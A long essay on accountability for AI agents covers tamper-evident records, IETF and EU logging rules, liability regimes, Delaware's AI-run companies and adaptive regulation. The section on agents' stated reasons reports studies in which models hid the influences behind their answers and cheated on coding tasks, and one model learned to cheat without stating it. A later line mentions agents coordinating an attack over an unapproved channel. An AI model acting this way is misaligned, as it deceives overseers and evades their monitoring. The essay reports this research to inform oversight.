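Transparency logs usually arrange fingerprints in a tree, so that people can check one entry without downloading the rest. With three entries, the log combines the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2, then combines the result with the fingerprint of entry 3 to produce the "root". To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the log's operator supplies the fingerprints of entries 1 and 3. The owner computes the fingerprint of entry 2 herself, combines the three in the same order, and checks that the result matches the published root. Even with 20 million entries, a proof needs only about 25 fingerprints, because each one roughly halves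 the part of the tree still to cover.

A dishonest operator could show one root to the owner and another to the comparison firm. Where this is a serious risk, Kühlewind and Birkholz would register records with several logs and check that the logs agree.

None of this ensures that a record is true. If the shopping agent's software writes a false entry and registers it at once, the log will preserve that entry unaltered. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose reducing this risk with remote attestation, in which a separate verifier checks a computer's evidence of what software it was running and how it was configured. A firm could still omit an event, and its chain would look complete. The other side's records may expose the omission, since the owner's agent would have a record of handing over a job missing from the firm's records. The proposal offers no solution when a service refuses to record what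 happened or when the operators in every role collude.

Tamper evidence is one of the few features discussed here that developers need to include from the start. If they add it later, it will preserve any edits already made to the records without revealing them.

### From a refused session to a hearing

The proposal is still at an early stage. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request to the IETF for a session to discuss forming a working group, the kind of body that writes its standards. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request, which listed an expected attendance of about 100. They wanted the group to define a common record format and a way to pass the linking identifiers between companies, while reusing existing standards for almost everything else.

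The IETF declined the request on 6 July, so its meeting in Vienna that month did not include the session. The document history of Kühlewind's proposal records the decision but no reason for it. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised architecture in September, and the subject was then on the programme for IETF 127 in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November.

The IETF agenda for the session excluded presentations of particular solutions. It began with the scope of the work, including the difference between logging and auditing, and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the proposed charter. The last substantial item was ten minutes of questions to the room, which the IETF usually uses to judge whether enough people want to do the work. It isn't clear whether the answers favoured forming a working group.

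In a reply on an IETF mailing list, the engineer Kieran Sweeney raised an early objection that may be hard to meet. Sweeney asked for guidance on delegation chains in which some steps use cookies, API keys (passwords for programs) or a company's own session tokens. The architecture relies mainly on OAuth, which isn't used when people give agents their own passwords, and those are the cases in which users most need a record.

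Delaying a decision on the format has an advantage. The field names in the draft are placeholders, and companies haven't yet built products that depend on them, so the names are easy to change. Meanwhile, agents are already acting, and their developers are keeping records in whatever form suits them. A company can keep the text of each delegation without waiting for the IETF. It could convert its old records to a standard format later, provided they contain the right facts.

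Other bodies may define these records first. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that the ITU group that writes security standards went from eight projects on agents to 25 in a year, including work on auditable records. The article also notes that standards can define what evidence an agent must leave but can't decide who has to comply, which takes a law or a contract.

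### The EU's logging duties

Three articles of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, set logging duties for systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Companies won't have to follow these articles until December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and check how it operates in use. The article does not list particular events for most systems, but for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the logs must cover at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

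Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or have it developed and sell it under their own name. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change either period.

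These duties probably wouldn't have helped the office owner, because an agent that buys office supplies is unlikely to count as high-risk. Even where they apply, they leave most of the choices in this section open. The three articles don't require a record of delegated authority, an independent holder or protection against tampering, so a provider could comply by keeping an ordinary log it can edit. An advantage of this vagueness is that technical standards can fill in the details and are easier to change than the Act. But the words "under their control" could leave gaps in the records of a delegation chain, because each company keeps its own part and nobody has to make the parts fit together.

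The six-month minimum is a compromise, because some disputes surface much later than others. The printer broke within a week, so even Stytch's 30 days would have been enough. An accountant who finds a strange payment at the end of the financial year may need records from eleven months earlier. US federal agencies must keep their security logs longer, under a May 2026 memorandum that requires logs to be searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year, according to FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage*. The extra months let analysts recheck old activity when they learn of a new sign of attack.

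If a rule-maker sets the retention period too long, they can shorten it later and have the surplus records deleted, but lengthening a period that was too short won't recover records that are already gone. One way to limit the damage is to let anyone with a plausible complaint freeze the relevant records until the dispute ends. The default period then has to last only until somebody notices the harm and finds out whom to ask, which could still take months if the agent is hidden.

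### Can investigators find the failure?

Records are useful only if someone can work out from them what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this automatically. They built a dataset called Who&When from logs of failed tasks in 127 multi-agent systems. Most of the tasks were questions that required web searches and other tools. Human experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the "decisive" step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success.

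The researchers tried giving a model the whole log at once, giving it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Better methods raised these figures within months. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West et al., 2025) asked a model to propose a cause for the failure, imagine the smallest correction, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This method found the decisive step in 47% of cases on the part of Who&When with automatically designed systems, compared with 17% for the baseline. Accuracy rose from 12% to 29% on 58 longer and harder logs from hand-built systems. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on failures with known causes. The researchers had either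 planted the error themselves or identified it by replacing steps and rerunning the task. The trained model beat much larger models available at the time by up to 18 percentage points.

All of these figures come from 2025 models, and current models are probably much better. But the experiments were easier than a real dispute in one respect, because the investigator had a complete log from every agent. The office owner needs three logs and probably wouldn't get even two.

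On the other hand, her question is simpler, because she only needs to know which company's agent failed, not which of its forty steps was decisive. If a delegation record shows whether the condition about refurbished goods reached the shopping agent, she can compare two lines of text without using a model. The Who&When logs contain what the agents said and did, but the hard part is often judging whether a step was a mistake. Explicit limits on authority make some of those judgements unnecessary, so they are worth recording even if automatic investigation keeps improving.

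Replaying a task, as *AgenTracer* did, also requires a record of the information the agent had at each step. An investigator can't rely on going back to the source, such as a shop's web page, because it may have changed since then. Keeping a copy of what each tool returned makes replay possible, but takes far more space than a list of actions and captures more private data.

### An agent's stated reasons

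Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the IETF proposal would include this text in interaction records where the model's developer exposes it. Experiments suggest that the text is often an incomplete account of why an agent did something, even though it looks like the most direct evidence.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased models' answers in two ways. In one, the correct answer to every sample question was option A. In the other, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, which lowered one model's accuracy by about 36 percentage points across 13 kinds of task. The models' written explanations gave other reasons and almost never mentioned either influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in models trained to reason at length. They added hints about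 the answer to questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Written reasoning can still be a useful lead. In an OpenAI study of models that cheated on programming tasks, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a monitor caught many more cases when it could read a model's reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning often included explicit plans to cheat. But when the researchers trained a model to avoid stating such plans, it learned to cheat without stating them. A rule that made companies liable for the contents of their agents' reasoning might encourage this kind of training.

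If the shopping agent's reasoning contains "the user wants a new printer, but this one is cheaper", that is strong evidence that the agent received the condition. Reasoning that doesn't mention the condition proves very little, so an investigator should give more weight to the delegation record. Reasoning is also among the most revealing things an agent produces, since it may discuss the user's health or finances at length, so it is a good candidate for early deletion when the purchase is routine.

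### What it costs to keep everything

An illustrative example suggests that companies could afford to record this much. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each of which makes 2,000 calls a day to tools or other services, and each call produces a 10-kilobyte record. The company would generate 20 million records a day, or 200 gigabytes. Keeping about six months of records (183 days) would take 36.6 terabytes of storage.

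Storing these records costs about $840 a month, or roughly $1 a year for each agent, at Amazon's 2025 list price of $0.023 per gigabyte a month for ordinary cloud storage in its main US region. Even if prices tripled, the cost would be about $3 a year per agent. Making records quickly searchable is more expensive than storing them. If it multiplied the bill by 20, the company would pay about $20 a year per agent, which is still small for software that makes 730,000 calls a year.

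The size of each record affects the cost more than the price of storage does. If the company saved everything in the model's context at each call, a record could easily reach 800 kilobytes, and the yearly cost would rise to about $81 per agent, not counting any search system. Most of that text would be the same from one call to the next, so saving only the changes would bring the cost back down. Fingerprints are only 32 bytes each, so six months of them for the whole company would fit into 117 gigabytes and cost less than $3 a month to store, plus the log operator's fee.

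Privacy is a much tighter constraint than storage cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one purchase in 500 leads to a dispute in which a good record is worth £100, so the average record is worth 20p. Storing it for six months costs about a seven-thousandth of a US cent. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in that time and a leak would do £20 of harm, the expected harm is 2p, and keeping the record is clearly worthwhile. A record of a conversation about a medical condition costs about the same to store, but a leak might do £2,000 of harm. The expected harm is then £2, ten times what the record is worth.

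Kühlewind and Birkholz would reduce the harm by registering only the fingerprint of a conversation in a transparency log and keeping its text elsewhere, under tighter control. The company can then delete the text when it is no longer needed, even though log entries are permanent. But if a record can contain only "approved" or "refused", anyone can compute both fingerprints and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each record before computing the fingerprint prevents this, as long as the number stays secret. The entry still reveals when an interaction took place.

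The identifiers that link records are also a privacy risk. A trace identifier lets an investigator follow a job from the owner to the seller, but it also lets companies along the way combine what they know about the owner. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only particular auditors can read it, or giving each service a different identifier where the services don't need to match their records.

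Access to records is easier to widen than to narrow, because revoking it doesn't undo what people have already learned. That favours starting with a short list of readers. The office owner could see the instructions her agent passed on, and the comparison firm could see what it received. If the two records didn't match, an auditor could read those from the rest of the chain, without learning what the shopping agent had bought for other customers.

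## Assigning liability before the harms are known

A good record can show whose agent bought the wrong printer, but someone still has to decide who pays. Liability rules seem to avoid the dilemma of control because courts apply them after harm occurs. A legislature that requires a particular design has to predict what that design will do, whereas a rule that careless people must pay for the harm they cause can cover harms that nobody has thought of yet. Such a liability rule also lets the companies that build and run agents choose the precautions, and they usually know more about the agents than a legislature does.

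Liability law dealt with some of the harms cars caused but not others. Someone hit by a car could usually find the driver, show what had happened and claim for medical bills. Nobody with lungs damaged by smog could show whose exhaust was to blame, so liability law did very little about air pollution. Liability can deal with an unforeseen harm only if the victim can find a defendant who is able to pay, the victim can prove that the defendant caused the harm, and money can repair the damage.

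### Finding someone who can pay

Thin identity, which links an agent to a legal person, is enough to find a defendant, but agents can easily escape it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal checks into agents, points out that an agent can now create other agents without registering them or recording the authority each one acts under. The legally responsible person may not know that these agents exist.

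The defendant also needs enough money to pay for the harm. Suppose a firm with £1 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance of doing £50 million of damage. The expected harm is £500,000, but the firm can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only £10,000. It has no financial reason to spend £50,000 on a safeguard that would remove the risk, even though that would prevent ten times as much expected harm. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Agents could make the problem more common, because a very small firm can now run many of them.

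Proving what caused a harm is difficult when several companies' agents were involved. Tamper-evident records help, but each agent may have done something that would have been harmless alone. Courts can hold every contributor liable for the whole loss and let them divide it among themselves, so the victim does not have to establish how much of it each one caused.

Courts may award compensation for a leaked diagnosis, but money can't undo that harm the way it can repair the loss of £240. Liability for such harms is useful mainly because it leads companies to take precautions, and they will take fewer if they don't expect to be caught.

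Small losses are a separate problem because most people don't claim for them. Suppose a fault in the comparison firm's agent costs 10,000 customers £240 each, or £2.4 million in total, and the firm could have prevented it for £100,000. If 2% of the customers claim and half of those win, the firm pays £24,000. Under a stricter rule that lets every claimant win, it pays £48,000, still less than the cost of prevention. More than about 4% of customers would have to claim under the stricter rule before prevention saved the firm money. For small harms, a cheap way to complain may matter more than which liability rule applies.

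### Four rules for one printer

Under fault liability, the office owner has to show that one of the firms failed to take reasonable care and that this cost her £240. Nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for a shopping agent, so courts would work it out case by case. This keeps the rule flexible but makes the first few lawsuits expensive and hard to predict. The victim also usually bears the loss from an unforeseeable harm, since a company isn't careless for failing to guard against something it could not have known about.

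Under strict liability, the comparison firm that operates the shopping agent would have to pay even if it had been careful and the owner's own agent had dropped the condition about refurbished goods. The firm might then recover the money from the AI company. When people know little about a technology, this rule gives companies a reason to look for undiscovered dangers, since they would have to pay for any resulting harm. But companies may also withdraw useful agents, particularly if they can't estimate how much they would owe.

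Product liability makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, again without proof of carelessness. It developed in response to dangerous products such as exploding bottles. An agent that buys the wrong kind of printer disappoints its user but doesn't endanger anyone, so this rule probably wouldn't help her.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, addresses the separate question of whether the purchase binds the owner. In Delaware, according to the legal newsletter The Innovation Attorney, an agent's contract binds the principal only if the agent had actual or apparent authority. The owner gave no actual authority to buy a refurbished printer. Apparent authority depends on what she led the seller to believe. If she let her agent shop with her payment details and the seller could not have known about her conditions, a court might well hold her to the purchase.

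A human agent who ignored the owner's instructions when buying something would generally have to compensate her for the loss. Because an AI agent can't owe compensation, agency law would protect the seller and leave the owner to claim against a company under terms of service that the company wrote.

| Rule | Who would probably pay for the printer | What the claimant must prove | Who bears a harm nobody could foresee |
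|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Whichever firm was careless, if either was | Lack of reasonable care, and that it caused the loss | Usually the victim |
| Strict liability for the operator | The comparison firm | That its agent's order caused the loss | The operator |
| Product liability | The owner, because nothing unsafe happened | A defect, the damage and the link between them | The manufacturer, unless the law excuses undiscoverable defects |
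| Principal bound by the agent's acts | The owner | Actual or apparent authority | The principal |

### What agency law can and can't do

Lawyers disagree about how much the law of agency can help beyond contracts. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) recognises that AI agents aren't agents in the traditional legal sense, but uses agency law and the economics of delegation to work out where they will cause problems. In one of Kolt's examples, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which websites the agent may use, when it must report back, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. Courts have been answering the same questions about human agents for centuries, using doctrines about authority, loyalty and delegation.

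Kolt is less hopeful about enforcement. People control human agents by tying their pay to results, monitoring them and threatening penalties. These methods might not work on AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret, at a speed and scale people can't follow. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and settle who is liable for them.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) think that much of what is needed already exists. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and look to software engineering for ways to avoid them. They argue that because an agent is software, engineers can limit what it is able to do, so there is little point in governing it with rewards and penalties. Much online commerce runs through APIs, the interfaces by which one program uses another's services. A shop's API could refuse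 any order above a certain amount until a person confirms it. They expect such controls, better model training and existing law to be enough, with people and companies remaining responsible.

Commercial pressure can help too. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices. The chief executive honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. A business that wants repeat customers has good reason to do this, at least while the mistakes cost it little.

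*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) argues that computer science has left one serious gap by neglecting the loyalty that human agents owe their principals and the position of third parties who deal with an agent. Suppose the comparison firm earned a larger commission on refurbished printers. Its agent could stay within every limit it was given and still choose the printer that paid the firm best. A record of the owner's instructions would not reveal this, so the record would also need to include the commission.

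Relying on existing controls makes the most sense when agents have to go through an API. Perplexity's shopping assistant used Amazon's ordinary web pages instead, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated over a message board that nobody had approved. Technical limits are therefore less dependable than Desai and Riedl suggest, especially for very capable agents. This doesn't undermine their view of responsibility, because companies that can't fully control their agents still decide whether to release them. That lack of control is more reason to make companies pay for the harm their agents cause.

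### US law in December 2026

Congress and the states legislated for "electronic agents" long before today's language models. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court can't reject a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no person is aware of it. An agent's purchase can therefore be a valid contract, but these laws don't settle whether an action that breaks the principal's instructions is attributable to the principal.

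The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. They may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no case in which a defendant had successfully used the argument that the bill bars. The best-known attempt was in Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The law firm Baker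 Botts thinks California's courts would probably have rejected the argument even without the new law.

AB 316 is still a sensible early rule. Legislators needed almost no foresight to write it, and it came before companies had built contracts or insurance policies around the opposite rule. If it turns out to be a mistake, the legislature can repeal it without requiring anyone to rewrite software. But it does little for victims who lack evidence. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill wouldn't make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

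### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has done much more about proof through its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law that was unclear about software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Agents already on sale stay under the old rules. However, a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change comes from a software update or the system's own learning, so many of these agents could soon fall under the new rules.

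Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. Free, open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A manufacturer is also liable for defects that arise later through updates it controls. It can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

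Several of the rules help people who can't see inside a product. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use. If proof is excessively difficult even with disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can contest all of these presumptions.

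The directive also gives companies a reason to keep legally required records. Its preamble treats a product as presumptively defective if it lacks the means of logging that EU or national law requires. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply, the maker of a high-risk agent that can't keep logs will be at a disadvantage in court. But where no law requires records, a developer might be better off keeping fewer, because it can disclose only what it has, unless judges readily find that proof is excessively difficult for the claimant.

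Under the directive, a victim who can't identify a responsible company in the EU can also ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself. The European Commission (2024) says the new rules ensure that there is always someone in the EU to claim from. That party may still be insolvent, and the directive permits but does not require member states to set up compensation funds for such cases.

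None of this would help the office owner, even if she lived in the EU. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work, data used even partly for work, and purely financial losses such as a bad purchase. Most mistakes by shopping agents will probably cause losses of that kind.

Companies also have a defence that is directly relevant to the dilemma of control. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under its control. The victim then bears the loss. If a developer keeps updating an agent, the period of control continues after the sale, so the defence should weaken as researchers learn more. Member states may keep existing laws that deny the defence, and may add new ones for particular kinds of product if the public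 interest justifies it.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered more of the agents' likely harms. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in claims under national law. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably withdraw the proposal, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) made the withdrawal official that October. Fault-based claims therefore remain under each country's own law.

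One benefit of leaving liability rules to EU member states is that 27 countries can try different rules and compare the results. They have much less freedom under the Product Liability Directive, which generally forbids stricter or looser national rules on the matters it covers. If its definition of damage proves too narrow for agents, the EU will have to amend it for every country at once, and it took 41 years to replace the previous directive.

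### Companies that agents run

Some lawyers would solve the problem of finding a defendant by letting an agent run a company that can own money and be sued. A victim then wouldn't need to find out which person was behind a particular act. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make this case for a new entity, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), in their Fortune article *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They argue that giving an agent a legal form would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Nay runs Norm Ai, which turns law into instructions for AI systems, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

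The Delaware General Assembly's draft law, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), gives each AIC one owner, called its member, and an AI agent as its manager. During a trial period, an AIC may test its business only with other organisations, not with consumers. Before dealing with them, it must disclose its owner's name and registration number, the limits on liability and the test's expected end date. The owner must keep all business records from the test, including everything the agent received or produced, for at least two years after it ends.

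Many legal claims depend on what a person knew or intended, and existing law doesn't make clear how to apply that to software. The Delaware General Assembly draft presumes that an AIC knows any fact its agent holds or could work out, and that the agent intended the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. For a capable model, "could work out" may cover a great many facts, so a court would probably have to narrow it.

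The main objection is that the AIC protects its owner from liability. WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* reports that the owner would not be liable for the AIC's debts unless the owner left it short of capital or used it to commit fraud or break the law. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, who drafted the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that it seeks to protect owners from liability for what the AI does. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that the state isn't trying to shield liability but to define where it falls. These descriptions are compatible, because liability assigned to the AIC generally does not extend to its owner.

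James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, has asked Delaware for documents about the plan. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* quotes his concern that it could protect powerful AI companies and their investors after reckless acts. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

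Ordinary companies protect their owners in much the same way, but they have human managers. Those managers can lose their jobs and reputations and, in serious cases, go to prison, as the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) points out. An AIC may have nobody who faces those consequences. AB 316 might not help, because an owner who relied on the company's separate legal status would not be arguing that the AI had acted autonomously.

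To make up for having no managers, an AIC would need assets that exceed its debts by a minimum amount, and it would have to hold that amount in cash or something close to it. The Secretary of State would set the amount, which matters because an AIC with little to lose has less reason to pay for safeguards. The small firm described earlier would need to have more than £5 million at stake before the £50,000 safeguard was worth buying. Organisations that deal with an AIC can ask for a guarantee or charge more for the risk, but a stranger whose computer its agent damages would have had no chance to do either.

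The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose is also a company run by AIs, but its owners could be held liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues also expect damages to influence the AIs directly, because paying damages leaves the company with less money and computing power to pursue its goals. That effect is untested. Owner liability doesn't require a new kind of company, since a legislature could make whoever deploys an agent liable for preventable harm under any legal form.

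### Taking the status away again

Delaware's draft is easier to reverse than most new legal forms. According to Fasken, the trial would last 30 months, each test could run for up to 24 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. Applicants would have to explain how they would close the business and show that they can shut off the agent. The official in charge could order an AIC dissolved immediately if it broke the rules. No AICs exist yet, because the legislature can't consider the bill before it returns in January 2027.

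Closing a company is still harder than switching off an agent, because an AIC might have signed a five-year lease, licensed software to a hospital or started a lawsuit. The draft requires the owner to perform any continuing duties or find someone else who will, but Fasken asks what would happen to the AIC's contracts and other legal obligations if the state shut it down for misconduct. Someone who discovers an injury after the dissolution could find that the company has no assets and the owner isn't liable.

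A legislature could end the protection for future acts, but removing it for past acts would break the terms on which owners had invested. In the Dartmouth College case of 1819, the US Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from rewriting a corporate charter because the charter was a contract. States responded by reserving the power to amend their company laws, and any law on AICs should explicitly reserve the same power.

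Politics could make the status permanent even if the law allows it to lapse. Company fees and taxes bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Fasken reports that possible income from AICs is part of the state's reasoning. By the time of a renewal vote, owners, lawyers and the state budget might all depend on the new form. Wyoming created the limited liability company in 1977, every other state had followed within about twenty years, and none has abolished it. The main reason is that these companies were useful, but their history suggests that legislators should not count on being able to abolish a popular type of company. If Delaware did let the status lapse, AICs might also be able to move to Argentina, where Congress has been considering its own bill.

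Waiting to create AICs does less harm than waiting to require records. An agent can already act for an ordinary company, which a victim can sue, and a legislature that waits from 2027 until 2030 to create AICs will lose little evidence. Delaware might learn something from a small trial, but it could learn much of the same by requiring existing companies to report what their agents do.

### What insurers' decisions reveal

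Insurers have money at stake when they judge a new risk, so their decisions might offer an early estimate of how dangerous agents are, but insurers have responded differently to AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. But in 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell cover for losses from AI tools that perform badly.

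An insurer may exclude losses caused by agents even if it expects them to be small on average, because many claims could arrive at once or because it lacks the past claims needed to calculate a price. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £100,000 in a year because of an agent. The expected total is £1 million. If the failures are independent, about ten companies claim in a typical year, and an insurer can easily cover them. If all the companies use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years but £1 billion in one year in 1,000 on average. The expected loss is still £1 million a year, but only a very large insurer could survive the year in which the model fails.

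Prices can also be misleading evidence because a liability premium reflects what policyholders are likely to have to pay, which can be far less than the harm they do. In the example of the faulty shopping agent, customers lost £2.4 million and the firm paid £24,000. An insurer would base its premium on the smaller figure. If agents are hard to trace and nobody keeps good records, liability insurance for them could be cheap because their victims can't prove their claims.

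Fasken asks whether AICs should have to carry insurance. Compulsory cover would help when owners can't afford to pay damages, as it did with drivers. Britain required it for cars in 1930, 27 years after number plates, when insurers had a long record of accidents on which to base their prices. Requiring insurance for agents before anyone was willing to sell it would in effect ban them. By 9 December 2030, the European Commission must report on how the EU's new directive is working, including whether companies can get product liability insurance.

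## Making rules that can be revised

The European Commission must report on the liability directive by December 2030. Scheduling a review like this is a common response to the dilemma of control. Legislators who know too little to write a lasting rule pass one now and commit to reviewing it later. The review is useful only if the reviewers have new evidence, the power to change the rule and a reason to use that power.

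Two families of methods address this lack of early knowledge. Anticipatory governance uses ongoing foresight, public engagement and early assessment, meant to help people respond sooner without relying on accurate predictions. In adaptive regulation, rule-makers assume that the first version of a rule will be partly wrong, so they include planned reviews, triggers or expiry dates that let it change as evidence arrives.

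### Anticipatory governance

David Guston, the political scientist who did much to popularise the term "anticipatory governance", describes it as a capacity that a whole society can build to manage new technologies while they can still be managed. Responsible innovation has similar aims. Genus and Stirling summarise four dimensions of it, drawn from Owen, Stilgoe and others: innovators should explore possible effects, listen to people outside their own circle, question their own purposes, and change direction as they learn. The OECD's 2024 framework for emerging technologies gives governments similar advice, and adds flexible regulation and international cooperation.

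For a registry of agents, the work might take a few months. The designers would write several accounts of how people might use the registry in ten years, including one in which the police search it routinely and one in which most agents never register. They would show these to shoppers, small sellers and privacy groups. If the police searches alarmed people, the designers could have two bodies each hold part of the link between identifiers and names before anyone registered, without needing to know which account would come true.

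Getting anyone to change direction is difficult. Genus and Stirling report a criticism that public engagement has stayed marginal because institutions make their main commitments elsewhere, often before they consult the public. They also find that writers on responsible innovation say little about differences in power. For example, it isn't clear who spoke for someone like the office owner at the workshop behind the pseudonymous identifier.

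One remedy is to give outsiders an enforceable right, for example to receive a written reply to each objection or to force a review. Consultation also has to continue after the launch. Collingridge wanted people to keep scrutinising a technology even after it was entrenched, because any judgement about its flexibility is provisional.

### Reviews, expiry dates, triggers and sandboxes

In a 2010 survey of American risk regulation, McCray, Oye and Petersen use the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that revise their rules when relevant knowledge appears and also take steps to produce that knowledge. A programme can easily revise its rules in response to new knowledge without helping to produce any.

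Aviation regulators, for example, investigate accidents and change the rules in response. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* reports that the chance of a fatal accident fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in the US and Canada in 1959 to about 1 in 29 million in the US or EU in recent years. The paper credits regulation with much of this, although aircraft and engines also improved greatly.

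A planned review can fail because nobody carries it out. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years. The EPA set a standard for lead in 1978 and didn't change it until 2008, when it cut the limit to a tenth of the old one. By then an environmental group had sued, and a court had ordered the agency to finish a review. The EPA had faced few consequences for missing the deadlines while the old limit stayed in force.

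A sunset clause is meant to prevent this by making a rule expire unless legislators renew it. But legislators may renew a rule out of habit or let it lapse by accident. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in March 2020 because the two houses and the president couldn't agree on a renewal.

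A rule may also expire before anyone has learned much from it. If Delaware's proposed trial of companies run by AI began at enactment, a two-year test that started in month six would finish in month 30. Officials would then have six months to study the results and persuade legislators to act before the law expired, and any lawsuit over an injury would probably still be going on. One solution is to estimate how long the slowest evidence the legislature needs will take to arrive, and set the expiry date after that.

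A trigger starts a review when a measured quantity, such as the number of stolen identifiers reported in a month, passes a set level. Unlike a fixed review date, a trigger responds to events. But it depends on honest reporting, and a registry that would face a review after 1,000 thefts has a reason to undercount them.

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under supervision before general release. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to provide one for AI, and Spain has already started. According to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, authorities can suspend a test if serious risks appear, and companies that follow the agreed plan don't face fines. Sandboxes are good for finding out whether companies can understand and apply a rule. They are less useful for predicting abuse, because criminals don't apply and the companies that volunteer know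 a regulator is watching.

### Five versions of MCP's authorization rules

The history of MCP, the shared format through which agents use tools, is probably the best record so far of people revising a rule for agents while use was growing. MCP's authorization rules cover how an agent gets permission to use a server's tools on someone's behalf. The table is based on the changelogs (Model Context Protocol, 2025, 2026) and the history in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

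| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | First release, with no required method for remote servers |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1, with dynamic client registration recommended |
| June 2025 | Agents' software must state which server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for others |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents become the preferred way to register, with the older method as a fallback |
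| July 2026 | Dynamic registration formally deprecated, and credentials tied to the service that issued them |

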